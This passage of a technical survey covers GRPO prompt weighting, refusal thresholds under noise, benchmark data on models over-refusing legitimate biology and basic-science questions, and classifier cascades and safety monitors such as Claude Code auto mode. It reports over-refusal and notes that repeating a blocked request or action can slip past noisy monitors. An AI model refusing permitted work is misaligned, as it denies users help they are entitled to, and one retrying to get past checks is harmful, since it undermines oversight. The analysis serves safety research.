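This average includes the groups whose answers all score the same, which contribute zeros. In the example, 57% of groups are mixed, and their average update is 7/8 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.54 times the true gradient. The zeros from the other 43% bring the overall average down to 7/8 of the true gradient. Although the advantages in mixed groups are wrong on average, the expected update has the right direction and gives no prompt too much or too little weight.

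Yang and colleagues say that the group average is unbiased across all groups, and that their theorem covers only the mixed ones. But they also say that the error can make a model learn too little from hard prompts and exploit easy ones too much. The calculation above shows no such effect on the average update for the advantages their theorem analyzes, before GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation. This calculation applies to the first update on a fresh batch, before clipping can begin.

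### Refilling the batch

The result could change if a program replaces groups whose answers all score the same instead of counting them as zeros. Suppose it draws new groups for the same prompt until one is mixed. Every prompt then supplies one mixed group, so its expected update is divided by the chance that a group is mixed. With eight answers per group, this multiplies the update by 1.76 at success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, by 1.01 at 0.5 and by 12.9 at 0.01. Training would then give extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts.

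Dynamic sampling in *DAPO* instead replaces a group whose answers all score the same with a group from another prompt. A group with mixed scores from the hard prompt still has 1.76 times the usual expected update, but the prompt enters the batch only 57% as often as without the filter, so the two effects cancel.

Suppose the program draws 100 groups from prompts with a success rate of 0.1 and 100 from prompts with a success rate of 0.5. About 57 of the first set and 99 of the second are mixed. The average updates from these mixed groups are 1.54 and 0.88 times the true gradients, so each set contributes a total of about 87.5 times its true gradient. Filling the batch back up to 200 mixed groups multiplies both totals by 1.28. Dynamic sampling therefore changes the overall size of the expected update and reduces its noise, but leaves the balance between prompts unchanged.

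Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) deliberately favour hard prompts in *Reinforce-Ada*. One version of their method keeps drawing answers to the same prompt until it has enough correct ones. Their objective is the average logarithm of the success rate p, which weights each prompt by 1/p, so a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 gets a weight of 10 and one with a success rate of 0.5 gets a weight of 2. They argue that solving a hard prompt teaches a model more than solving an easy one again, and report that training converged up to twice as fast for the same number of generated answers.

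Many groups whose answers all score the same would include a different score if they were larger. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of a set of problems in one attempt but 81.3% within 256 attempts. Xiong and colleagues object that a filter like DAPO's may keep a model from ever learning the hardest problems. On average these problems keep their share of the update, but they contribute rarely, because at a success rate of 0.01 only 8% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers.

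### History-aware weighting

To correct the error they identified, Yang and colleagues multiply each answer's advantage by

λ × exp(± |group average − C|)

where C is a running estimate of the model's average success rate over recent batches, and λ is a constant. The sign is positive for correct answers to prompts that look harder than average and for wrong answers to prompts that look easier. It is negative for the rest. If C is 0.5 and one of eight answers is correct, the exponential multiplies the correct answer's advantage by 1.45 and the wrong answers' advantages by 0.69.

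They tested the method, HA-DW, on three models and three training algorithms. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five maths tests, first without the weighting and then with it.

| Model | GRPO | GSPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 → 48.7 | 47.1 → 49.2 | 46.8 → 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 → 52.5 | 50.2 → 51.7 | 50.7 → 53.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 → 27.1 | 24.9 → 25.8 | 26.5 → 28.1 |

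Average accuracy on two programming tests rose by 1.6 to 3.4 points. Five repeated GRPO runs with the 4-billion-parameter model gave statistically significant gains on all five maths tests. On MATH-500, the improvement came from the two hardest of the five difficulty levels, where accuracy rose by 3.4 points.

The gains may be slightly inflated. The average of 48.7 for GRPO on the smaller Qwen model is the best result from seven values of λ tried on the same tests, and λ = 1 gave 47.4. Models trained with HA-DW also wrote longer answers. When both methods had the same budget of generated tokens, the gain fell from 2.2 points to 1.5.

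### Was a bias removed?

Even without HA-DW, the average update has no bias of this kind, at least before division by the standard deviation, so HA-DW must work in some other way. Applied to the undivided advantages, it mainly changes how much each prompt counts. With C at 0.5 and λ left out, it multiplies the expected update by 1.29 at success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and by 1.01 at 0.5. With C at 0.7, the factors are 1.55 at a success rate of 0.1, 1.03 at 0.5 and 1.09 at 0.9, so hard prompts gain the most.

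HA-DW does not reliably bring advantages closer to their true values either. For the prompt with a success rate of 0.1, a correct answer's true advantage is 0.9, and GRPO's average estimate is 0.79. With C at 0.5 and λ at 1.3, the λ used in the main result, HA-DW raises that average to 1.39. Yang and colleagues prove that a suitable λ reduces the error, but the suitable range depends on the prompt's difficulty and on whether the answer is correct, while training uses the same λ for all prompts and answers.

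The experiments also suggest that HA-DW's improvement comes from how it weights prompts. Doubling the group size to 16 removes about 70% of the error at a success rate of 0.1, but it raised average accuracy by only 0.5 points, compared with 2.1 for HA-DW with groups of eight. Applying HA-DW only to hard prompts raised accuracy from 46.5% to 48.2%, compared with 48.7% for the full method. Replacing C with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 gave between 47.8% and 48.1%, although according to the theorem the error changes direction at 0.5.

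The experiments do not test the effect of refilling the batch. The listed settings turn filtering off in every run, including those labelled DAPO, so groups whose answers all scored the same apparently stayed in the batch as zeros.

Favouring hard prompts also makes training depend more on the verifier, and the answers it passes are more often wrong on hard problems. When Yang and colleagues reversed the rewards on some hard prompts, accuracy fell to 43.5% with GRPO and 44.1% with HA-DW, so HA-DW lost most of its advantage over GRPO.

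Similar methods do not depend on the claim of bias. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantages of correct answers to hard prompts and presents this as a way to train more efficiently. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, accept that the group average is unbiased over all groups, but deliberately add a bias. They trained models to grade solutions to maths and programming problems, using rewards with several levels. With such rewards, GRPO can encourage a bad answer merely because the others in its group are worse. CoRPO prevents this by keeping the baseline at or above the minimum score for an acceptable answer. Models trained with CoRPO on programming did better on maths than those trained with GRPO, and models trained with CoRPO on maths did better on programming.

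### Dividing by the standard deviation

The original GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the balance between prompts. The standard deviation is 0.33 when one of eight answers is correct and 0.5 when four are, so dividing by it triples the advantages in the first case and doubles them in the second. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias, because it gives extra weight to questions that are very hard or very easy for the model.

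Groups whose answers all score the same weaken the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. With very large groups, the division makes a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 count 1.67 times as much as one with a success rate of 0.5, relative to their true gradients. With groups of eight, the ratio is only 1.25, because the hard prompt's answers often all fail, and division can't amplify an update of zero. In a simulation with groups of eight and success rates from Big-Math, Bay and Yearick found that prompts with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 supplied 17.0% of the total update with the division and 14.3% without it.

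Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO, removes the division, which leaves the expected update proportional to the true gradient. It also stops dividing by each answer's length, which had weakened the penalty on long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO kept accuracy about the same and made wrong answers much shorter. The shorter answers probably come from the change to length, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether the difficulty bias does harm.

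The division may even help on hard prompts. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Part of this difference may come from larger steps, since the division at least doubles every advantage. Each simulated prompt also had its own parameter, so extra weight on hard prompts could not make the others worse, whereas in a language model it could.

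## Refusal thresholds

One can describe refusal as a threshold decision, in which a trained language model makes a noisy estimate of how harmful a request is and refuses if the estimate exceeds a cut-off. If harmless requests become rarer towards the cut-off, noise increases over-refusal, the refusal of requests the model should have answered. This description fits some of the evidence, but many wrong refusals recur too consistently for run-to-run noise to explain them.

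### Does a language model have a cut-off?

A language model writes a refusal token by token, like any other answer, without an explicit rule that compares a harm score with a limit. But applying a fixed cut-off to noisy readings of harm makes the probability of refusal rise smoothly with harm, and a model that refused at random with that probability would behave identically. The threshold description can therefore be useful even if the model has no cut-off.

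Signal detection theory separates how well an observer tells two kinds of case apart from how readily the observer reports one of them. If a model refuses a share H of harmful requests and a share F of harmless ones, the two quantities are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is 1. The distance between the average harmful and the average harmless reading is d′. The position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them is c, and a lower c means more refusals.

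In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured discriminability (d′) and response bias (c) in 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's request. The average c was 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing, and all 13 models showed a drop. Discriminability changed less, for example from 2.46 under prompts that stressed answering to 2.25 under prompts that stressed evidence. With d′ fixed at 2.46, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of harmful requests from 75% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 3.7% to 6.3%.

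We can calculate d′ and c from any pair of refusal rates, so doing so does not show that a model behaves as if it had a cut-off. The better evidence is that system prompts changed c much more than d′. However, the estimates for the three proprietary models are based on only 28 to 30 requests per condition.

Two other studies changed the models themselves. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) places a model's implicit cut-off at the score where it chooses to act half the time. Four models were trained to imitate copies of themselves whose internal activity had been altered. This moved the cut-off without significantly changing sensitivity. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found a direction in three models' internal activity along which harmful requests score higher than harmless ones. Removing it reduced refusals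 of harmful requests to almost zero in one model and below 15% in the other two, so these models seem to use something like a harm score when deciding whether to refuse.

### How noise changes the refusal rate

Let x be the reading that a request would receive without noise, t the cut-off and e the noise, which averages zero and has variance σ². Let G(t) be the share of requests with x above t. The model refuses when x + e exceeds t, or equivalently when x exceeds t − e. For a given value of e, it therefore refuses a share G(t − e) of requests, which is approximately

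G(t) − e G′(t) + ½ e² G″(t)

The middle term disappears on averaging over the noise. G falls as t rises, at a rate equal to the density of requests f(t), so G″ is minus the slope of that density. This gives

refusal rate ≈ G(t) − ½ σ² f′(t)

Where the density slopes downward, f′ is negative and noise adds refusals.

Suppose the noiseless readings of harmless requests follow a standard normal distribution and the cut-off for refusal is 2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 then raises the refusal rate from 2.3% to 3.7%, as in the earlier example with these numbers. The slope of the density at 2 is −0.108, so the formula predicts an increase of ½ × 0.25 × 0.108, or 1.35 percentage points, close to the exact 1.41.

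*Welfare measurement and measurement error* (Chesher and Schluter, 2002) derives approximations of this type for measures of poverty and inequality. In these approximations, the effect of the error depends on its variance but not on the form of its distribution, and an analyst can estimate it from the noisy data. In the refusal example, the density of the noisy readings has a slope of −0.115 at the cut-off. Using that slope to correct the observed 3.7% gives 2.2%, close to the true 2.3%. A developer with an estimate of the noise in a classifier's score could make the same correction.

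### Wrong refusals per harmful request stopped

The base rate, here the share of requests that are harmful, determines how many users these small percentages affect. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the readings of harmful requests follow a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the result for a million requests.

| | No noise | Noise of 0.5 |
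|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 22,700 | 36,800 |
| Harmful requests refused | 977 | 963 |
| Wrong refusals per harmful request stopped | 23 | 38 |

The noise adds about 14,000 wrong refusals and lets 14 more harmful requests through. Among clearly harmful requests, the density is still rising at the cut-off, so noise lowers the refusal rate. Disguised harmful requests mostly have readings below the cut-off, as harmless ones do, so noise would cause the model to refuse more of them.

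Raising the cut-off to 2.24 brings refusals of harmless requests back to 2.3%, but the model then refuses only 94.3% of harmful ones, compared with 97.7% without noise. Moving the cut-off can correct the bias in one group's refusal rate but not restore the accuracy lost to noise.

### Refusals that change between runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model picks its tokens). A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 responses.

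Many of these changes involved partial answers. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. The judge was also noisy. When one model gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts at temperature 0, the judge labelled them inconsistently for nine of the prompts.

Some of the results fit the threshold model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose labels changed rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Labels were least stable for requests whose harmfulness is debatable. For 89% of prompts about copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs gave the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm had agreement that low.

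The rate of full compliance was lowest at the highest temperature, at 3.0%. Added noise should have raised it, because these models refused most of the harmful prompts and noise would have pushed some readings below the cut-off. Larsen suggests that very random sampling may produce incoherent text that does not help with the request. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models on factual questions and found that temperature increased sensitivity as well as shifting the criterion. Temperature changes what a model writes, so it is a poor stand-in for noise added to a fixed reading.

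Refusals can vary even at temperature 0. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), GPT-5.1 Chat refused to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement in six of 20 runs and scored it in the other 14. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), one cause is that the order in which the computer adds numbers depends on which requests it processes together, and the resulting rounding differences can change a token. Between repeated runs, 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed, and the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

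The noise may still be harmful despite that cancellation. Two runs with the same settings are equally noisy, so they should have the same refusal rate on average, even if the noise has raised both rates. To detect the bias, researchers would need to compare noisy runs with less noisy ones while holding everything else fixed.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took prompts that six production models had refused and repeated each one four times. The prompts came from benchmarks of benign and controversial requests. Of about 4,500 combinations of model and prompt, only 399 (9%) clearly produced both refusals and other responses. The true figure may be higher, since Jordan counted a reply only when two judge models agreed on its label. Even so, most of these refusals would probably recur if the user asked again.

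A model can wrongly refuse the same prompt every time even if its errors average zero across prompts. For example, it may consistently overestimate the danger of one harmless question and underestimate that of another. The slope formula also covers these errors, because the overall refusal rate is the same whether or not the error changes between runs. But repeating a prompt cannot reveal these errors or average them away.

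### Refusals of legitimate biology

An offset shifts every reading in a class in the same direction. If readings are normally distributed, noise can move a refusal rate towards 50% but never past it. A rate above 50% on plainly harmless requests therefore suggests an offset or a misplaced cut-off.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 and found such rates in three. It used 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set had the same task but different targets: an ordinary human protein (benign), a protein from a more dangerous pathogen (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism (dual-use). The table shows how often some of the models refused.

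| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Comparing successive versions of Claude Opus helps separate noise from a systematic shift. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, three of 703 matched responses changed from an answer to a refusal and three changed the other way, as expected from noise. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 112 changed to a refusal and one changed to an answer. Version 4.7 refused far more benign requests than 4.6, and it could not improve on dual-use requests because 4.6 already refused all of them.

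The refusals also don't follow a single scale of biological danger. GPT-5.5 refused borderline requests less often than benign ones. The four Anthropic models refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of benign requests to design an enzyme, so the type of task apparently affected the estimate of danger. Almost all of their refusals cited safety policy in a similar way, and Weidener and colleagues think a separate filter may have produced them. The right refusal rate for the dual-use requests is also debatable, since they all described legitimate research.

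Later models can have the same problem. According to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 refused 8.0% to 99.4% of questions on five of eight biomedical benchmarks. On two sets of medical questions, the refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as how drugs act on receptors.

### Blank images and low-resource languages

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank image to every request in a test. With the image, the refusal rate for harmless requests on sensitive topics rose from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one open model, the image caused 32 of 100 such requests to change from an answer to a refusal and none to change back, so its effect is an offset rather than noise.

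Refusals of neutral requests rose by two points or less in three of the four commercial models. A shifted cut-off would explain this only if neutral requests lie very far below it. If the readings were normally distributed, the shift that raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on sensitive topics from 12% to 63% would also have raised its rate on neutral ones from 2% to about 29%, but that rate stayed at 2%. The image may instead affect only the readings of sensitive requests. The direction of the effect also varies between models. The open model Pixtral 12B complied with 81% of harmful requests when the blank image was attached, up from 48%.

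In languages with little training data, the errors mostly let harmful requests through. Aziz and colleagues found that three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten well-resourced languages, including English and Chinese, but 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili and Khmer. For two of the models, the low-resource rate was about 30%. Noise alone could not have lowered the rate below 50%, and the models' internal harm scores had shifted downward. The scores still separated harmful from harmless requests well in most of these languages, so the problem was that many harmful requests scored below the cut-off.

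### Setting the cut-off from costs

If a request has probability p of being harmful, answering it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed harmful request. Refusing it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a wrong refusal. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

p > cost of a wrong refusal / (cost of a wrong refusal + cost of a miss)

If missing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the model should refuse when the probability that a request is harmful exceeds 1%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* analyses decisions of this kind. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that if each class's base rate is multiplied by how bad it is to misclassify that class, the best classifier depends only on the ratio of the two products. So if harmful requests become ten times rarer, the old cut-off remains right only if a miss becomes about ten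 times as bad.

In the example with one harmful request in 1,000, a cut-off of 2 is best if a miss is 999 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, the best cut-off is 2.58 without noise and 2.72 with noise of 0.5. Noise makes the reading less informative, so the base rate and how bad each error is should count for more. Raising the noisy model's cut-off from 2 to 2.72 reduces wrong refusals from 38 to about nine for each harmful request it stops, but it then stops only 87% of harmful requests.

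Zhang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the blank image, which also reduced compliance with harmful requests. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the image added 51 wrong refusals per 100 harmless requests and prevented 18 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests. If 1% of such sensitive requests were harmful, the change would be worthwhile only if a harmful answer were at least 280 times as bad as a wrong refusal. For GPT-4o mini, the figure would be about 670.

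### Calibrating the scores

The cost rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 10% of requests with a score of 0.1 are harmful. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested whether developers can trust the probabilities that models return, using six datasets for moderation, safety and document search. In moderation, they aimed to let through as many requests as possible while keeping the harmful share of those below a chosen limit, such as 15%.

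With well-calibrated scores, a developer could let through everything that scores below 0.15, but this rule exceeded the limit in 42% of the settings that could be evaluated. Choosing the most permissive cut-off that had met the limit on a labelled sample did no better, exceeding it in 52%. The winner's curse helps explain this failure, because searching for the most permissive cut-off that meets the limit favours cut-offs that met it partly by luck.

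A third method accepts a cut-off only if a statistical test indicates that the true harmful share is unlikely to exceed the limit. The share exceeded the limit in 7.8% of the settings where the method returned a cut-off, but with a limit of 5%, the method returned a cut-off for only 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset. The test needs at least 45 labelled requests below the cut-off to certify a limit of 5%, and 2,302 to certify 0.1%, even if none of them is harmful. The guarantee also requires later requests to resemble the labelled sample. Between 44% and 67% of the requests in the moderation tests were harmful, far more than the one in 1,000 in the example.

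Developers correct an offset best by calibrating separately for each affected group. Aziz and colleagues used harm scores learned from well-resourced languages and set a new cut-off for each low-resource language. One or two harmful and harmless examples per language often improved classification. Their full method used 32 examples of each kind to determine when to strengthen or remove the internal harm signal. It raised the average gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests to 54.5 percentage points, compared with 33.6 for the better of two existing methods.

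### Averaging several readings

Averaging k independent readings divides the noise variance by k and, by the slope formula, reduces the extra refusals by about the same factor. In the first example, averaging four readings lowers the refusal rate for harmless requests from 3.7% to 2.6%, close to the 2.3% without noise. If a request must instead pass every one of several checks, each check adds another chance of a wrong refusal.

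For a model that only answers or refuses, a developer can take a majority vote instead. At temperature 1, Larsen found that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of five runs on 90.3% of prompts, and the majority of three runs agreed with it on 94.8%. These figures measure consistency and don't show whether the decisions were correct. Voting also multiplies the computation required and cannot correct refusals that occur on every run, which were apparently the large majority in Jordan's tests. A user can also exploit noise by repeating a harmful request, since a single low reading may be enough for it to pass.

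### Graded answers

With a hard cut-off, a tiny change in the reading can turn a complete answer into a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material, then refused a differently worded request for the same information.

OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to produce what it calls safe completions. The model can answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest alternatives. In reinforcement learning, its reward is

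reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a general answer scores 0.6 and 1.0. The general answer earns 0.6 and the detailed one 0.2. A bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 earns only 0.1, however safe it is.

Grading the response reduces the effect of each error but does not remove the average effect of noise. Suppose a model gives full help up to a reading of 1 and none above 3, with help falling linearly in between. For the harmless requests in the first example, noise of 0.5 raises the average share of help withheld from 4.1% to 5.6%, about the same increase as with the hard cut-off. But an error of 0.5 in a single reading removes at most a quarter of full help.

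The training scores also have a ceiling of 1, so errors in the safety score of a perfectly safe answer can only lower it.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. Human reviewers compared the models' answers to prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. However, automated graders found that it gave slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illicit activity. These failures tended to be less severe than the refusal-trained model's.

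GPT-5 and o3 differed more. On questions related to biological weapons, automated graders judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so safe completions may explain only part of the difference.

Graded answers also make refusal rates harder to interpret. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 models often gave partial, hedged help with dual-use requests, which a count of refusals would miss. Some cut-offs remain. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should still refuse when a user clearly intends harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is designed to keep the boundary between answering and refusing and change only the text of refusals, adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

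## Classifiers in sequence

Developers often protect a deployed model with a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every request and one that uses more checks only the requests the first passes to it. The first stage may be a small language model or an activation probe, a simple classifier that takes as input numbers the protected model already computes while processing the request. Each stage applies a threshold to a noisy score, and the rule for combining their decisions determines the direction of the overall error.

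### All must agree, or one is enough

A standard cascade flags a request only if both stages flag it. Other systems flag a request if any of their classifiers does. Suppose each of two classifiers flags 90% of harmful requests (its recall) and 5% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

Suppose two classifiers each flag 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent and the system flags a request only when both classifiers do, it flags 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of harmful requests and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of harmless ones. If either classifier's flag is enough, the system misses only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful requests but flags 9.75% of harmless ones. If the classifiers make exactly the same errors, the system misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones under either rule.

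Real systems usually fall in between. If each classifier flags a share r of one kind of request, and their verdicts on that kind have correlation ρ, both flag a share

r² + ρ r(1 − r)

| Errors | Both must flag: recall | Both must flag: false positives | Either may flag: recall | Either may flag: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 0.25% | 99% | 9.75% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 85.5% | 2.6% | 94.5% | 7.4% |
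| Fully shared | 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% |

Combining two classifiers can create a bias that neither has alone. If each flags a borderline request half the time and their errors are independent, the system flags it 25% of the time when both must flag it and 75% when either is enough.

Requiring agreement helps most when harmful cases are rare. *Agentic Security*, a 2026 paper on automated searches for software vulnerabilities, gives an example in which 5% of candidates are real vulnerabilities. Requiring a second stage to agree raises the share of flagged candidates that are real from 14% to 57%. The paper also notes that this gain depends on the stages making independent errors, which is unlikely when they are two differently worded prompts to the same model.

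Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for each stage of a two-stage classifier in use. Claude Code is a programming agent, and auto mode decides whether it may carry out an action without asking the user. The first stage gives an immediate yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second stage reasons about the actions the first flagged.

On 10,000 real actions, the second stage reduced false positives from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. The standard error of that 17% is about five percentage points because the sample is small. Both stages use the same model and almost the same prompt, so their errors are probably related.

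### Recall measured on what the first stage passes

Suppose 100 harmful requests arrive. The first stage sends 80 of them to the second, which catches 72. The second stage's recall is 90% on the requests it receives, but the cascade's recall is 72% on all 100, because the first stage cleared 20 that never reached the second.

In auto mode the gap is smaller, because the first stage approves few dangerous actions without sending them to the second. The second stage blocked about 89% of the dangerous actions it received, and the whole cascade blocked 83%.

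A poor first stage can discard most of the cases that the second stage would have caught. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested classifiers on web attacks, including types absent from their training data. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, detected 99% of one such type when it checked all traffic. When a simple text-pattern model forwarded only the most suspicious 20% of traffic to Jev, the cascade detected 19%. With a small language model as the first stage, the cascade detected 79%.

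Retraining the second stage only on requests forwarded by the first cannot recover the harmful requests that the first stage misses. In the example with 100 harmful requests, the second stage might learn to catch all 80 that reach it. Its measured recall would then be 100%, but the cascade's recall would be only 80%. The second stage would also have no training examples of the other 20, so it might clear them even if developers later loosened the first threshold and those requests reached it.

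The second stage's training data would also have the wrong base rate. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the first stage passes on 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, 1.6% of the requests in that data are harmful. Scores calibrated on that data would be much too high for unscreened traffic. If developers used the cascade's verdicts as labels to train a new first stage, they would label 28 of the 100 harmful requests harmless.

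Comparisons between systems can have the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions that a safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These figures do not give the rates for all sessions. If the safety system flagged auto-mode sessions three times as often, harm found this way would be more common in auto mode overall. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) avoids this mistake by not applying an error rate found among flagged test questions to the full benchmarks.

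### Many checks of one conversation

A monitor that checks every turn is more likely to raise a false alarm in a long conversation, just as the filter for training data was with long documents. If each check of a harmless conversation has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 50 checks is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If the errors are fully shared, it stays at 1%.

Even auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce at least one false alarm in 18% of sessions with 50 independent checks. Auto mode therefore lets the agent try a safer approach after a block instead of ending the session. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the user has to approve actions manually. But if an agent attempted the same dangerous action three times, and each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time.

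At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block. False alarms alone would produce the same figure if each session had 26 harmless actions, each with an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, though Anthropic takes the figure as evidence that the check is useful.

Long prompts create a similar problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. A probe that used the highest value of a running average missed only 1.7%, but it wrongly flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts, whose average length was over 900,000 tokens, compared with 1.0% of short ones. The probe selected in the end used the highest weighted average over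 any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts.

Developers can also require several flagged tokens in a row before the monitor raises an alarm. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) finds that this suppresses isolated false alarms, so developers can lower the threshold. However, the first alarm does not come earlier, because the monitor raises it only after the full run of flags.

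Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, control the false-alarm rate for the whole conversation. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. To set the threshold, they count how many of n safe calibration conversations would trigger at least one alarm. If that number is k, they choose the highest threshold for which

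(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ permitted false-alarm rate

With a limit of 5%, at most four of 99 safe conversations may trigger an alarm. The method does not require independent errors, because it counts each conversation only once. The limit holds on average over possible calibration samples. A stricter version makes exceeding the limit unlikely for any one sample, but usually catches fewer unsafe conversations.

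Both versions kept false alarms within the chosen limits on maths solutions and harmful conversations. They detected about the same share of wrong maths solutions as *E-valuator* (2025), a more complex method that accumulates evidence over successive steps, and raised the alarm earlier, about halfway through a solution. Detection depended heavily on how good the scores were. The monitor caught nearly all harmful answers in a dataset that its scoring model was specially trained for, but fewer than 80% of harmful conversations in another.

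As with cut-offs for single requests, the guarantee can fail when new data differ from the calibration data. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a threshold calibrated on one collection of conversations flagged all 120 harmless conversations sampled from another.

### When the fallback makes the same mistakes

In some cascades, a first model that uses little compute decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a stronger model, the fallback. The cascade is more accurate than the fallback alone only if the first model is right more often than the fallback on the cases it keeps. Suppose it keeps 600 of 1,000 cases. If the first model is right and the fallback would be wrong on 30 of those, and the reverse is true on 20, the cascade gets 10 more cases right than the fallback alone, a gain of one percentage point.

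*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this design in September and October 2026. Jev and a similar model, Perplexity's Decider, judged essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, with three inexpensive language models as fallbacks. The tests covered 5,003 judgements from nine sets of texts with human ratings.

When Jev made its most confident errors, 96% of the fallbacks' verdicts repeated them, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Consulting a fallback on these cases would therefore rarely have corrected the error.

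In the main runs, cascades starting with Jev were less accurate than the best single judge on six of the nine sets. Across all test conditions with the inexpensive fallbacks, the largest gain in accuracy was 2.7 percentage points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence threshold using the test answers. Decider cascades gained at most 1.7 points, largely because the Decider was already the best single judge on most sets. In the main runs, cascades starting with Jev still matched the best language model for less than half its cost on seven of the nine sets.

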